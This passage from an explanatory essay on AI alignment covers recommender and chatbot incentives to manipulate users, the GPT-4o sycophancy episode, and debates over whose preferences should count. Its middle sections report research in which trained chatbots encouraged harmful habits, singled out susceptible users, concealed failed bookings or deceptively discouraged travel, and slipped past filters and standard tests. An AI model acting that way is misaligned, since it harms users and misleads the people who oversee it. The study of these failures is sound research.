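3. Training can find the behaviour that changes them.
4. Nothing else in the system or around it outweighs the gain.

A system can satisfy the first two and never manipulate anyone, so each claim needs evidence of its own.

### Scores that depend on people

Recommender systems learn almost entirely from human responses, and chatbots learn partly from the judgments of paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons for companies to train chatbots on their users' reactions as well: user feedback is free to collect, satisfied users are good for business, and feedback from individuals helps a chatbot adapt to each of them.

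The best objection is that much of the reward used in training now comes from automatic checks, such as tests of the model's code, which flattery cannot affect. The argument therefore applies only to systems whose work people judge, but there are many of these, including companions, tutors, advisers and sales agents.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Whether a system has an incentive to change people depends on how its choices affect its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram shows the system's decision, the score it is trained to raise, and other relevant variables. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B.

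Take a feed that shows either political or apolitical posts and earns a point for each click. In simplified form, its diagram has three arrows:

posts → clicks

posts → opinion

opinion → clicks

Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect clicks indirectly, because reading posts can change someone's opinions, which influence what that person clicks on next.

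The feed has an *instrumental control incentive* on opinion if the longer route makes a difference to its score. To check, imagine that the feed keeps showing whichever posts are best for its score, but that the user has the opinion she would have had after seeing some other posts, d. The incentive exists if this changes the expected number of clicks, whichever of the best strategies the feed follows:

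E[clicks, given the opinion that d would have produced] ≠ E[clicks]

Suppose a feed's best strategy is to show political posts, and people who have been reading them click on 60% of them. If the same people had been reading apolitical posts, they would click on only 45% of the political ones. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the change in people's opinions, so the feed has an incentive to change their opinions.

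Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable in question, to the score. The user's opinion after reading lies on such a path. Her opinion before reading also affects her clicks, but it isn't on such a path because the feed can't change it.

A feed that records only clicks can still exploit opinions missing from its data. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The feed's results therefore depend on interests it has no record of, and it can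 learn that certain posts lead to more clicks later without representing the reason.

The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. It also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A feed could earn more clicks by teaching people enough about chess to enjoy chess videos, and the arrows in the diagram would be the same.

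### Why longer horizons matter

Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive exists even for a single recommendation. People read a post before deciding whether to like it, and a post that stirs them up may be more likely to get a reaction. The incentive is stronger over a longer period because changing a person once can lead to many later reactions.

Suppose a user clicks on 50% of gardening posts and 40% of angry political posts, but once she has seen one angry post, she clicks on 70% of later ones. If training scores the feed on one recommendation, a gardening post is the better choice. If it scores the feed on ten, angry posts are better, because they bring an average of 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7 clicks, while gardening posts bring 5.

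### Simulated users whose preferences shift

The early demonstrations used simulated users, since nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximized engagement with the next item to one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a whole series. The simulated users chose less randomly when they had particular preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them towards those preferences.

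The table shows total engagement for each recommender. It also shows what the same items would have been worth to users under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The researchers used random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
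|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement by moving users with fairly similar tastes into one small region of the possible preferences. Judged by the users' original preferences, the items it showed them were worth about nothing, though whether the old or the new preferences should count is a separate question. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, but less.

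Similarly, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a standard reinforcement learning method recommending political content consistently learned to polarise simulated users early on, so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more often.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that keeping a recommender short-sighted does not reliably prevent it from learning to change its users. They distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that training reveals. A short-sighted training procedure can hide the incentive to change users because it never compares long-term results, but a small change to the procedure can reveal it again.

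In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent decides at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. An agent trained to maximize only its current step's reward should never cooperate, and agents with ordinary training almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a learner run side by side and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Cooperation now often spread, because copies that happened to cooperate had better scores when the procedure compared them. Q-learning, another standard method, failed the same test in three runs out of five, even without population-based training.

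The researchers also simulated a news service. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster too. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

These simulations are poor evidence about real people. Krueger and colleagues built the shifts in readers' interests into their simulated news service, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to influence users. The simulations do show that an ordinary training method will exploit a chance to influence users if there is one, and that engineers can create the problem without changing the objective.

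### What real platforms have shown

Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the long-horizon case has practical relevance. Its importance depends on how much a feed can change its users.

In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who kept the chronological one to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively.

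Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried to make people more peaceable by changing their social media feeds. They recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X and used a browser extension to control the order of posts on their desktop computers for six months around the 2024 US election. Some participants kept the normal ranking, while others got one of five alternatives, most of which favoured posts likely to appeal across political divides. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This effect is small, but it is larger than the gap's average growth over two years in recent decades.

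The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that platforms benefit from changing people for the worse. Under the new rankings, use of Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, but use of X rose by 0.32 minutes. At least on X, then, the usual ranking did not maximize the time these participants spent. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings.

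Feeds can evidently change people, usually by small amounts. Several earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. But none of this research shows that training favored ranking systems because they changed people. X's ranking may have shifted opinions as a by-product of promoting posts that got a response.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

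Training can produce many more tactics in a chatbot than in a recommender, because a chatbot can write anything, while a recommender can only choose among existing posts. Williams and colleagues tested whether training a chatbot would produce harmful tactics.

The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Further training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. The rounds continued, each with the updated model, until the ratings stopped rising.

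The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk about problems such as gambling or drinking | Support for the harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim the booking had worked, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
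| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after going ahead | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user to go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from the pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called this plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

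This happened faster than the researchers expected. The main reason to doubt that training will produce manipulation is that it can reinforce only what a model tries, and a model with safety training should rarely try encouraging an addict. Williams and colleagues did nothing special to make the model explore new behaviour and relied on random variation between its replies. That was enough because some replies are always slightly more indulgent than others, and if those get slightly better ratings, the next round starts from a more indulgent model. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

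### Singling out 2% of users

Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Most now gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority still rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot could read background notes, similar to a commercial assistant's memory feature, that described users in the minority as gullible or overdependent on it.

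Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The training objective rewards treating the two groups differently, because a model that encouraged everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%, and one that encouraged nobody would miss the high ratings available from the 2%.

The model also learned to target susceptible users when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to target the people who liked red, and did so faster than it had with people described as gullible. In another version, nothing distinguished the two groups until they began to talk. The model then made more mistakes in choosing whom to target, behaving harmfully in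 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

Standard tests often missed this behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even models trained only with exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and for the model trained with 2% exploitable users, the differences disappeared. One of the sycophancy tests adds a user's guess to a quiz question and checks whether the model changes its answer. Such questions contain nothing like the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Even a test with a realistic mix of users would find that behaviour in only about one conversation in 50, so an average score could easily hide it.

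Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. Personalisation removes that protection because it gives the model the information it needs to tell users apart.

### Two mitigations that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

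The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This worked better, though no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often let this through, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. This manipulation is also harder for users to discover than a false booking, which they would learn about at the airport, because those who decide not to travel might never find out they were misled.

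The filter was good at detecting open encouragement of harmful habits, and few of the therapy conversations it passed were problematic. The trained model still learned to encourage those habits, apparently by extrapolating from the borderline replies that got through. Removing the worst examples does not help enough if the remaining ones all favor the same behavior.

The researchers then looked at how a model trained in the therapy setting reasoned in notes hidden from the user. Training had never rewarded the notes themselves. In them, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. These justifications resemble the motivated reasoning that researchers later found in Claude Mythos 5, and they make the notes a poor place to look for an admission of bad intent. Such notes may also not reflect how a model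 reaches its answer.

### How far the experiment generalises

The users in this experiment were language models, and the researchers designed their feedback so that a chatbot could exploit it. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, simulated users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and then gave better ratings, a setup Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also chose the 2% figure, so it is not an estimate of how many real people would reward harmful answers.

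The conversations were also short, with only one or two chatbot replies. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training on the short ones. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that today's training methods can produce the slow manipulation that the argument about long horizons predicts.

It shows that if a recognisable group of users rewards harmful answers, ordinary training can produce a model that identifies those users and gives them harmful answers, without anyone intending this. It does not establish whether such groups exist among the real users of deployed systems, or whether other parts of those systems' training would prevent this.

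### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of commercial chatbots combine several rewards. In simplified form,

total reward = a · (score from reward models) + b · (user feedback)

where the developer chooses the weights a and b. Flattery may earn a thumbs up and lose points elsewhere, and training will reinforce it only if the gain is bigger than the loss.

OpenAI appears to have got this balance wrong in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update released on 25 April flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

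The update had added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as writing that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This closely matches the fourth claim. The incentive to flatter had been there all along, but another part of the training had outweighed it until the company's changes weakened that part.

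According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's automated evaluations before release did not catch the problem, and nobody had told the human testers to look for sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but users in A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI released the update. The users' approval had helped cause the problem, and it was also treated as evidence that the model was fine.

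This is OpenAI's own account, and the update changed several things at once, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not fully explain the flattery. Public complaints got the update withdrawn within days, but people complained because the flattery was crude and everyone received it. A chatbot that misled only 2% of its users would attract far fewer complaints, and those users would be giving it thumbs up. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, so 2% would have been 10 million people.

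### Can raters and users hold it back?

Paid raters can provide a check on user feedback, but they can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to judge each answer to a difficult reading question or programming task. After training on human preferences, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming tasks.

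Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Unlike the study by Williams and colleagues, the experiment used real people, although the stakes were lower and the behaviour was less extreme. The evaluators had too little time to check the answers properly, which suggests that the danger is greatest when answers are hard to verify, because that is when a model gains most from sounding right.

Users might also protect themselves by abandoning a chatbot that is bad for them. Companion apps' manipulative goodbyes did make people more likely to say they would quit, but those were open pleas that annoyed them. Flattery seems to make people less likely to leave. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or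 harming someone.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. These are stated intentions after brief contact, and the effect on actual relationships is unknown. But the results give reason to doubt that the market will punish sycophancy, since users preferred it and the harm falls partly on a friend or partner who doesn't rate the conversation.

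*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often this happens outside experiments. It used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Claude might do this by confirming their belief that others were persecuting them, for instance, or by writing personal messages for them to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were much more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters.

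That low rate counts against the strongest form of the argument. Something evidently outweighs the incentive in the great majority of conversations, whether it is safety training, the other rewards or the fact that most people ask about things like spreadsheets. The classifier also measured only the potential for harm, and users often asked for the validation they got, so these conversations don't prove that training taught Claude to manipulate anyone.

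However, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with greater potential for this kind of harm. Real feedback therefore has, at least to some extent, the flaw that Williams and colleagues built into their simulated users. A developer who rewarded thumbs up without correcting for this would train the model to have more of these conversations.

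## Whose values count when a system can change them

A developer who wants to correct for misleading thumbs-up ratings has to decide what standard to correct them against. Users who asked Claude to confirm that others were persecuting them got what they wanted, at least at the time. Telling a model to do what people value does not settle whether it should have agreed with them, because what people choose, what they say they want and what they would think a week later can differ, and a conversation with the model may change all three.

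### Four things a system could aim for

Suppose a woman watches short videos until two in the morning most nights but says she wants to be asleep by eleven. A system that goes by her choices will offer another video, while one that goes by her stated preference will switch off at eleven. On reflection, she might want early nights before work but not on Fridays, and a system could try to infer that. It could also follow shared norms about how a decent video service treats its viewers, such as making it easy to stop watching.

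Choices are the easiest of these to record. Methods that learn from them usually assume that people pick what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. In the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = e^(β·U(c)) / Σ e^(β·U(x))

where the sum runs over all the options x and U is how much the person values each one. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that developers use to fit reward models to raters' comparisons.

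But people's mistakes are not random, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out. The wording of a choice sways people, and they misjudge small probabilities. A system that takes choices at face value could conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Engineers can try to model the mistakes as well, but the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. A person's choices are even compatible with the theory that she systematically pursues what she does not want.

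Asking people directly avoids some of this. But their answers depend on when they are asked and what they know then, and the woman with the videos may say eleven o'clock because it sounds responsible.

What people would want on reflection sounds like a better standard than either, but it can only be partly applied. A system can give someone a missing fact and ask again. Philosophers have described an ideal observer who knows everything and judges calmly and impartially, but nobody can put a real person in that state and record what she prefers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also doubt that each person has a single true set of preferences.

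People can apply the norms of a role without knowing what anyone is privately thinking. If a pupil asks a tutor to write his essay and she does, she satisfies his preference but fails as a tutor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards like these. The people affected would negotiate the standards, which would differ for each kind of system.

### Are preferences all there is to value?

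Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" to describe the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values and that an aligned system is one that satisfies them. One of their objections is that a preference is only a ranking. It shows that someone put one film above another, but not whether she found it funnier or had already seen the other one. Without knowing the reason, a system cannot predict what she would think of a third film. The assistant that cooks more and more vegetables for Alice makes the same kind of error, because she eats them only for her health.

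One proposed alternative is to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty or health, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

Weighing two options sometimes fails to show which is better. Their example is someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking them equally good. If they were exactly equal, an extra €100 on one side should decide it, but it obviously doesn't. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives every option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A system that maximizes such a function might therefore steer her towards one country before she has made up her mind.

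A preference can also be a poor guide to what is good for a person, or for anyone else. People who have very little often learn to want very little, and some people want to hurt others. Expected utility theory explains how to satisfy a preference efficiently but doesn't address whether it should be satisfied.

There are two good replies in defense of preferences. First, they are measurable: a company can ask thousands of people which of two answers they prefer, but it has no comparable test for whether a model treats them with dignity. Second, deferring to a stranger's preferences protects her autonomy, because anyone who claims to know her real values better than she does could otherwise justify almost any interference in her life.

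Measurability is a weak argument for making preferences the target, since it was also the main advantage of clicks, but it is a reason to keep using preferences as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and think a reward learned from preferences can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality. They also argue that current training is based less on preferences than its developers make it sound, because raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than report what they personally want.

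Concerns about autonomy are harder to answer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely build them into their proposal. Their ideal assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When the options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others on her behalf. But they also write that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, which is what a defender of preferences worries about. They want society to settle such norms collectively, but for now the companies that train the models mostly write them.

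### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The preferences a system has to discover also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers train a model on ratings from a single point in time, while its users and the world keep changing. Carroll and colleagues add that the model itself may help change those preferences.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A system in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. The paper replaces this fixed function with a family of functions, R_θ. Here θ stands for the "cognitive state" of the person scoring the system's actions, which includes anything that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's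 actions can change θ, so the same action can earn different scores from the same person at different times, and the designer has to decide which scores count.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob starts out unconvinced. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he remains one for as long as the system keeps showing it. If it stops, he goes back to his old views. His judgement of each action depends on which Bob one asks:

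| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unconvinced Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first push costs 100, because the unconvinced Bob judges it, and every later push earns 100 from the converted Bob. Over T steps,

always pushing = −100 + 100 · (T − 1)

never pushing = 10 · T

After two steps, never pushing leads 20 to 0. After three, pushing leads 100 to 30, and after ten, 800 to 100. Any system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob at once and never stop. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks has an objective much like this sum, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

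Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an assistant scored on how well it carries out requests could similarly raise its score by persuading the user to ask for easier things.

A real person in Bob's place wouldn't convert after one video, but a slower change gives the same result if the system plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the person can change in only one way and can't change back. If her long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough period every best strategy includes changing her.

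The numbers in this example could be challenged, since Bob would score the first push at −10,000 if he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist. But the converted Bob could raise his numbers too, and neither has any reason to stop. Another objection is that the sum is right and Bob is better off converted, since he is satisfied in nine steps out of ten. This assumes that satisfaction at different times can be added up and that a point for the old Bob is worth the same as a point for the new one. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Even someone who accepts them might hesitate to let a company change people whenever the change makes them easier to please.

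### Holding people to their first preferences

An obvious remedy is to judge everything by the preferences Bob had at the start, when he was unconvinced. By those preferences, ten pushes score a total of −1,000 and ten steps of doing nothing score +100, so the system leaves him alone.

This works only if the starting preferences are good ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, he will initially favour more conspiracy content. If he later drifts back to his old views, the system will convert him again, because it still uses the scores he gave at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because the system has kept him wanting more of that content.

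A therapy chatbot could do the same to a patient. In another of their examples, developers train a reward model on Charlie's current preferences, then train the chatbot to satisfy it over long conversations. Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would have begun to question them on his own. A good therapist would sometimes say things Charlie dislikes at the time, but this reward model scores those replies low.

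A system that follows a person's original preferences can still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His assistant encourages him and he becomes one, but as a side effect his preferences change and he hates being a poet. By his original preferences, the assistant should keep encouraging him forever, even though he now rates every further step at −10.

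Sometimes people want a system to hold them to an earlier decision. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. The assistant can't hold her to her decision if it always obeys her latest request, but always obeying the first would mean she could never change her mind.

### Eight definitions of alignment

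Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count. Besides Bob and Derek, they use the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but once one has got her moving, she is glad of it and wants more, even when she is tired again.

The table shows what the system would do under each definition if Bob starts out unconvinced and Diana starts out tired.

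| Judgement that counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment, added up | Convert | Leave alone | Nudge |
| The person's at the end | Convert | Make a poet | Nudge |
| The person's at the start | Leave alone | Make a poet | Leave alone |
| The one she would have had without the system | Leave alone | Make a poet | Leave alone |
| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
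| The person's now, ignoring all later effects | Leave alone | Make a poet | Leave alone |
| One that the designer has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Every version of the person, who must all do at least as well as without the system | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Judging a system by people's views at the end is even more permissive than adding up their satisfaction along the way, because it ignores the objections they had before the system changed them. Carroll and colleagues think chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, because raters judge an answer after it may have flattered or misled them.

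Using the preferences people would have had without the system's influence avoids locking them into their initial ones. But it also rules out helping anyone improve their preferences, and it still makes Derek a poet. A system that considers only the present moment can still change someone in one step, and it ignores later harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. If the designer picks one judgement as correct, the result depends on picking well, which was the original problem.

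The remaining two definitions are safe in all three cases because they have the system do nothing. The last is the authors' own proposal. It requires that

expected score of the system's behaviour under R_θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under R_θ

for every state of mind θ that the person could reach. Among the behaviours that pass, the system picks one that it could not improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This does not ban all influence, since a tutor may change a pupil in ways that every version of the pupil welcomes. But one dissenting version is enough to block the system. The tired Diana scores ten nudges at −1,000 and ten steps of peace at +100, so the trainer must leave her on the couch.

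Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in these toy examples, which prove that each definition can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### Education, therapy and radicalisation

Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical, with the same scores and the same rules for how each person changes. Yet most people would object to converting Bob, and many would forgive the trainer. So no formula that uses only these scores can allow the nudge and forbid the conspiracy videos. One could reply that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the videos are true. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could collect all such facts for every situation a general-purpose system might meet.

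A rule on AI systems changing people's values would have to define which changes are legitimate. Education, therapy and radicalisation are useful test cases because all three can change what people care about, and hardly anyone would want to ban the first two.

A person's approval afterwards does not distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation. Adults are glad that somebody made them learn to read, and recovered patients are usually glad of their therapy. But the committed extremist is also grateful to his recruiter, and Bob is grateful to the system that converted him.

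Approval beforehand is a better test. Unlike Bob, a patient who goes to a therapist to overcome a fear has chosen the direction of the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who deliberately change their own values, for instance by practising an art form so that they come to appreciate it. But a five-year-old cannot approve of an education whose benefits she does not yet understand. And some people willingly join extremist groups with little idea of who they will be a year later.

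A third possibility is to allow changes that come from learning something true. This covers most of education but fits therapy less well, because a patient who practises resisting a compulsion for longer and longer is not mainly acquiring information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such cases, along with gradual drift and deliberate commitment, genuine value change, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Radicalisation often relies on falsehoods, but a recruiter can also be very persuasive with carefully selected true stories of injustice.

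It may be more useful to ask whether the person can still question the change and reverse it. Good teachers give pupils the means to disagree with them, and therapy normally aims at a patient who no longer needs the therapist. A recruiter who cuts people off from their friends and discredits every other source of information takes those means away. A developer could partly check for this by measuring whether users still see opposing views and talk to other people. This test is also imperfect, because nobody can unlearn how to read, and someone can adopt a vile opinion while remaining free to drop it.

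None of these tests is enough alone, though the last comes closest to something an engineer could use. It also explains fairly well why people react differently to Bob and Diana. Diana can go back to her phone and tell the trainer to stop, but the converted Bob no longer sees a reason to object.

### Aligned for whom?

Even if a system could settle what one person values, it would usually have to serve many people at once. Economists have a well-known argument for adding their preferences together. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person and the system maximize expected utility, share the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum:

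U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which of these people she would be should give each the same chance. All of this assumes that everyone's preferences are complete and that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute these assumptions.

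The result also depends on what one asks people. In a hypothetical case from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories. If every answer counts equally, the stories' writers are outvoted, although one might think they should have a veto. Similarly, if most raters do not notice a certain kind of insult, a model trained on their average judgement will learn to treat it as harmless.

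Weighting people differently has its own drawbacks. In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue that no system trained on human feedback can at once represent diverse values closely, need only a manageable amount of data and computing power, and withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that it makes no sense to call a complex system aligned without further detail. LaCroix asks instead whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". The paper borrows the idea of a principal, someone on whose behalf an agent acts, from economics and separates three sources of misalignment. The objective can be a bad proxy, the principals may be unable to see what the system is doing, and there may be several principals who want different things.

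Software that predicts where crime will occur can suffer from all three. It learns from arrest records, which partly measure where the police have been. It therefore sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, and they make more arrests there. The police department and the company may be satisfied with the software, while residents, who had no say in its design, cannot inspect it or easily challenge it. By contrast, LaCroix attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to its narrow and precise goal, which directly affects few people. A general-purpose chatbot has a broad, imprecise goal and directly affects many people.

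LaCroix also argues that "the values of humanity" are not a usable target, because there are effectively no preferences that everyone shares, and values general enough for everyone to accept, such as justice or welfare, are too vague to train a system on. Unanimity is a very strict requirement, though. Societies forbid murder and fraud without it, and language models seem to learn such basic values easily, as Belrose and Pope argued. LaCroix's argument is stronger where a chatbot has to take a position that some reasonable people reject, for example on how strictly to raise a child.

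People who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing them. LaCroix accepts this as part of the answer but points out that a fair vote does not fix a bad proxy or make a system easier to inspect. People with more money and expertise also tend to have more influence over the procedure.

### The cost of agreeing on everything

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the difficulty. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective is a function that scores every possible situation between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and they exchange messages about the scores they expect. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores probably differ by no more than a small amount ε.

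Nayebi proves that in some cases, whatever method the agents use, the number of bits they have to exchange is at least proportional to

M · N² · log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum amount of communication, and going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies it by 10,000. The proof assumes agents who are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact. Real people and machines would presumably find it harder. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable".

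That conclusion is stronger than the formula alone supports. Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable when the resources needed to solve it grow exponentially, and here they grow only in proportion to M. Agreement becomes infeasible if the number of objectives is enormous, which happens if people need a separate agreement about every situation, since thirty yes-or-no facts can distinguish more than a billion situations. But human values may have more structure than that, because one principle, such as not reading other people's letters, covers many cases. The theorem is also about the worst case. It proves that agreement requires this many resources for some objectives and starting beliefs, but not that it does for ordinary ones. Nayebi also gives a procedure by which the agents always reach agreement eventually.

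For each objective, all the agents in the model estimate the same function, so they differ only in what they believe about the situation. The model doesn't easily account for people who understand each other perfectly but still want different things, such as the writers and readers of the copyrighted stories. More communication may not help them.

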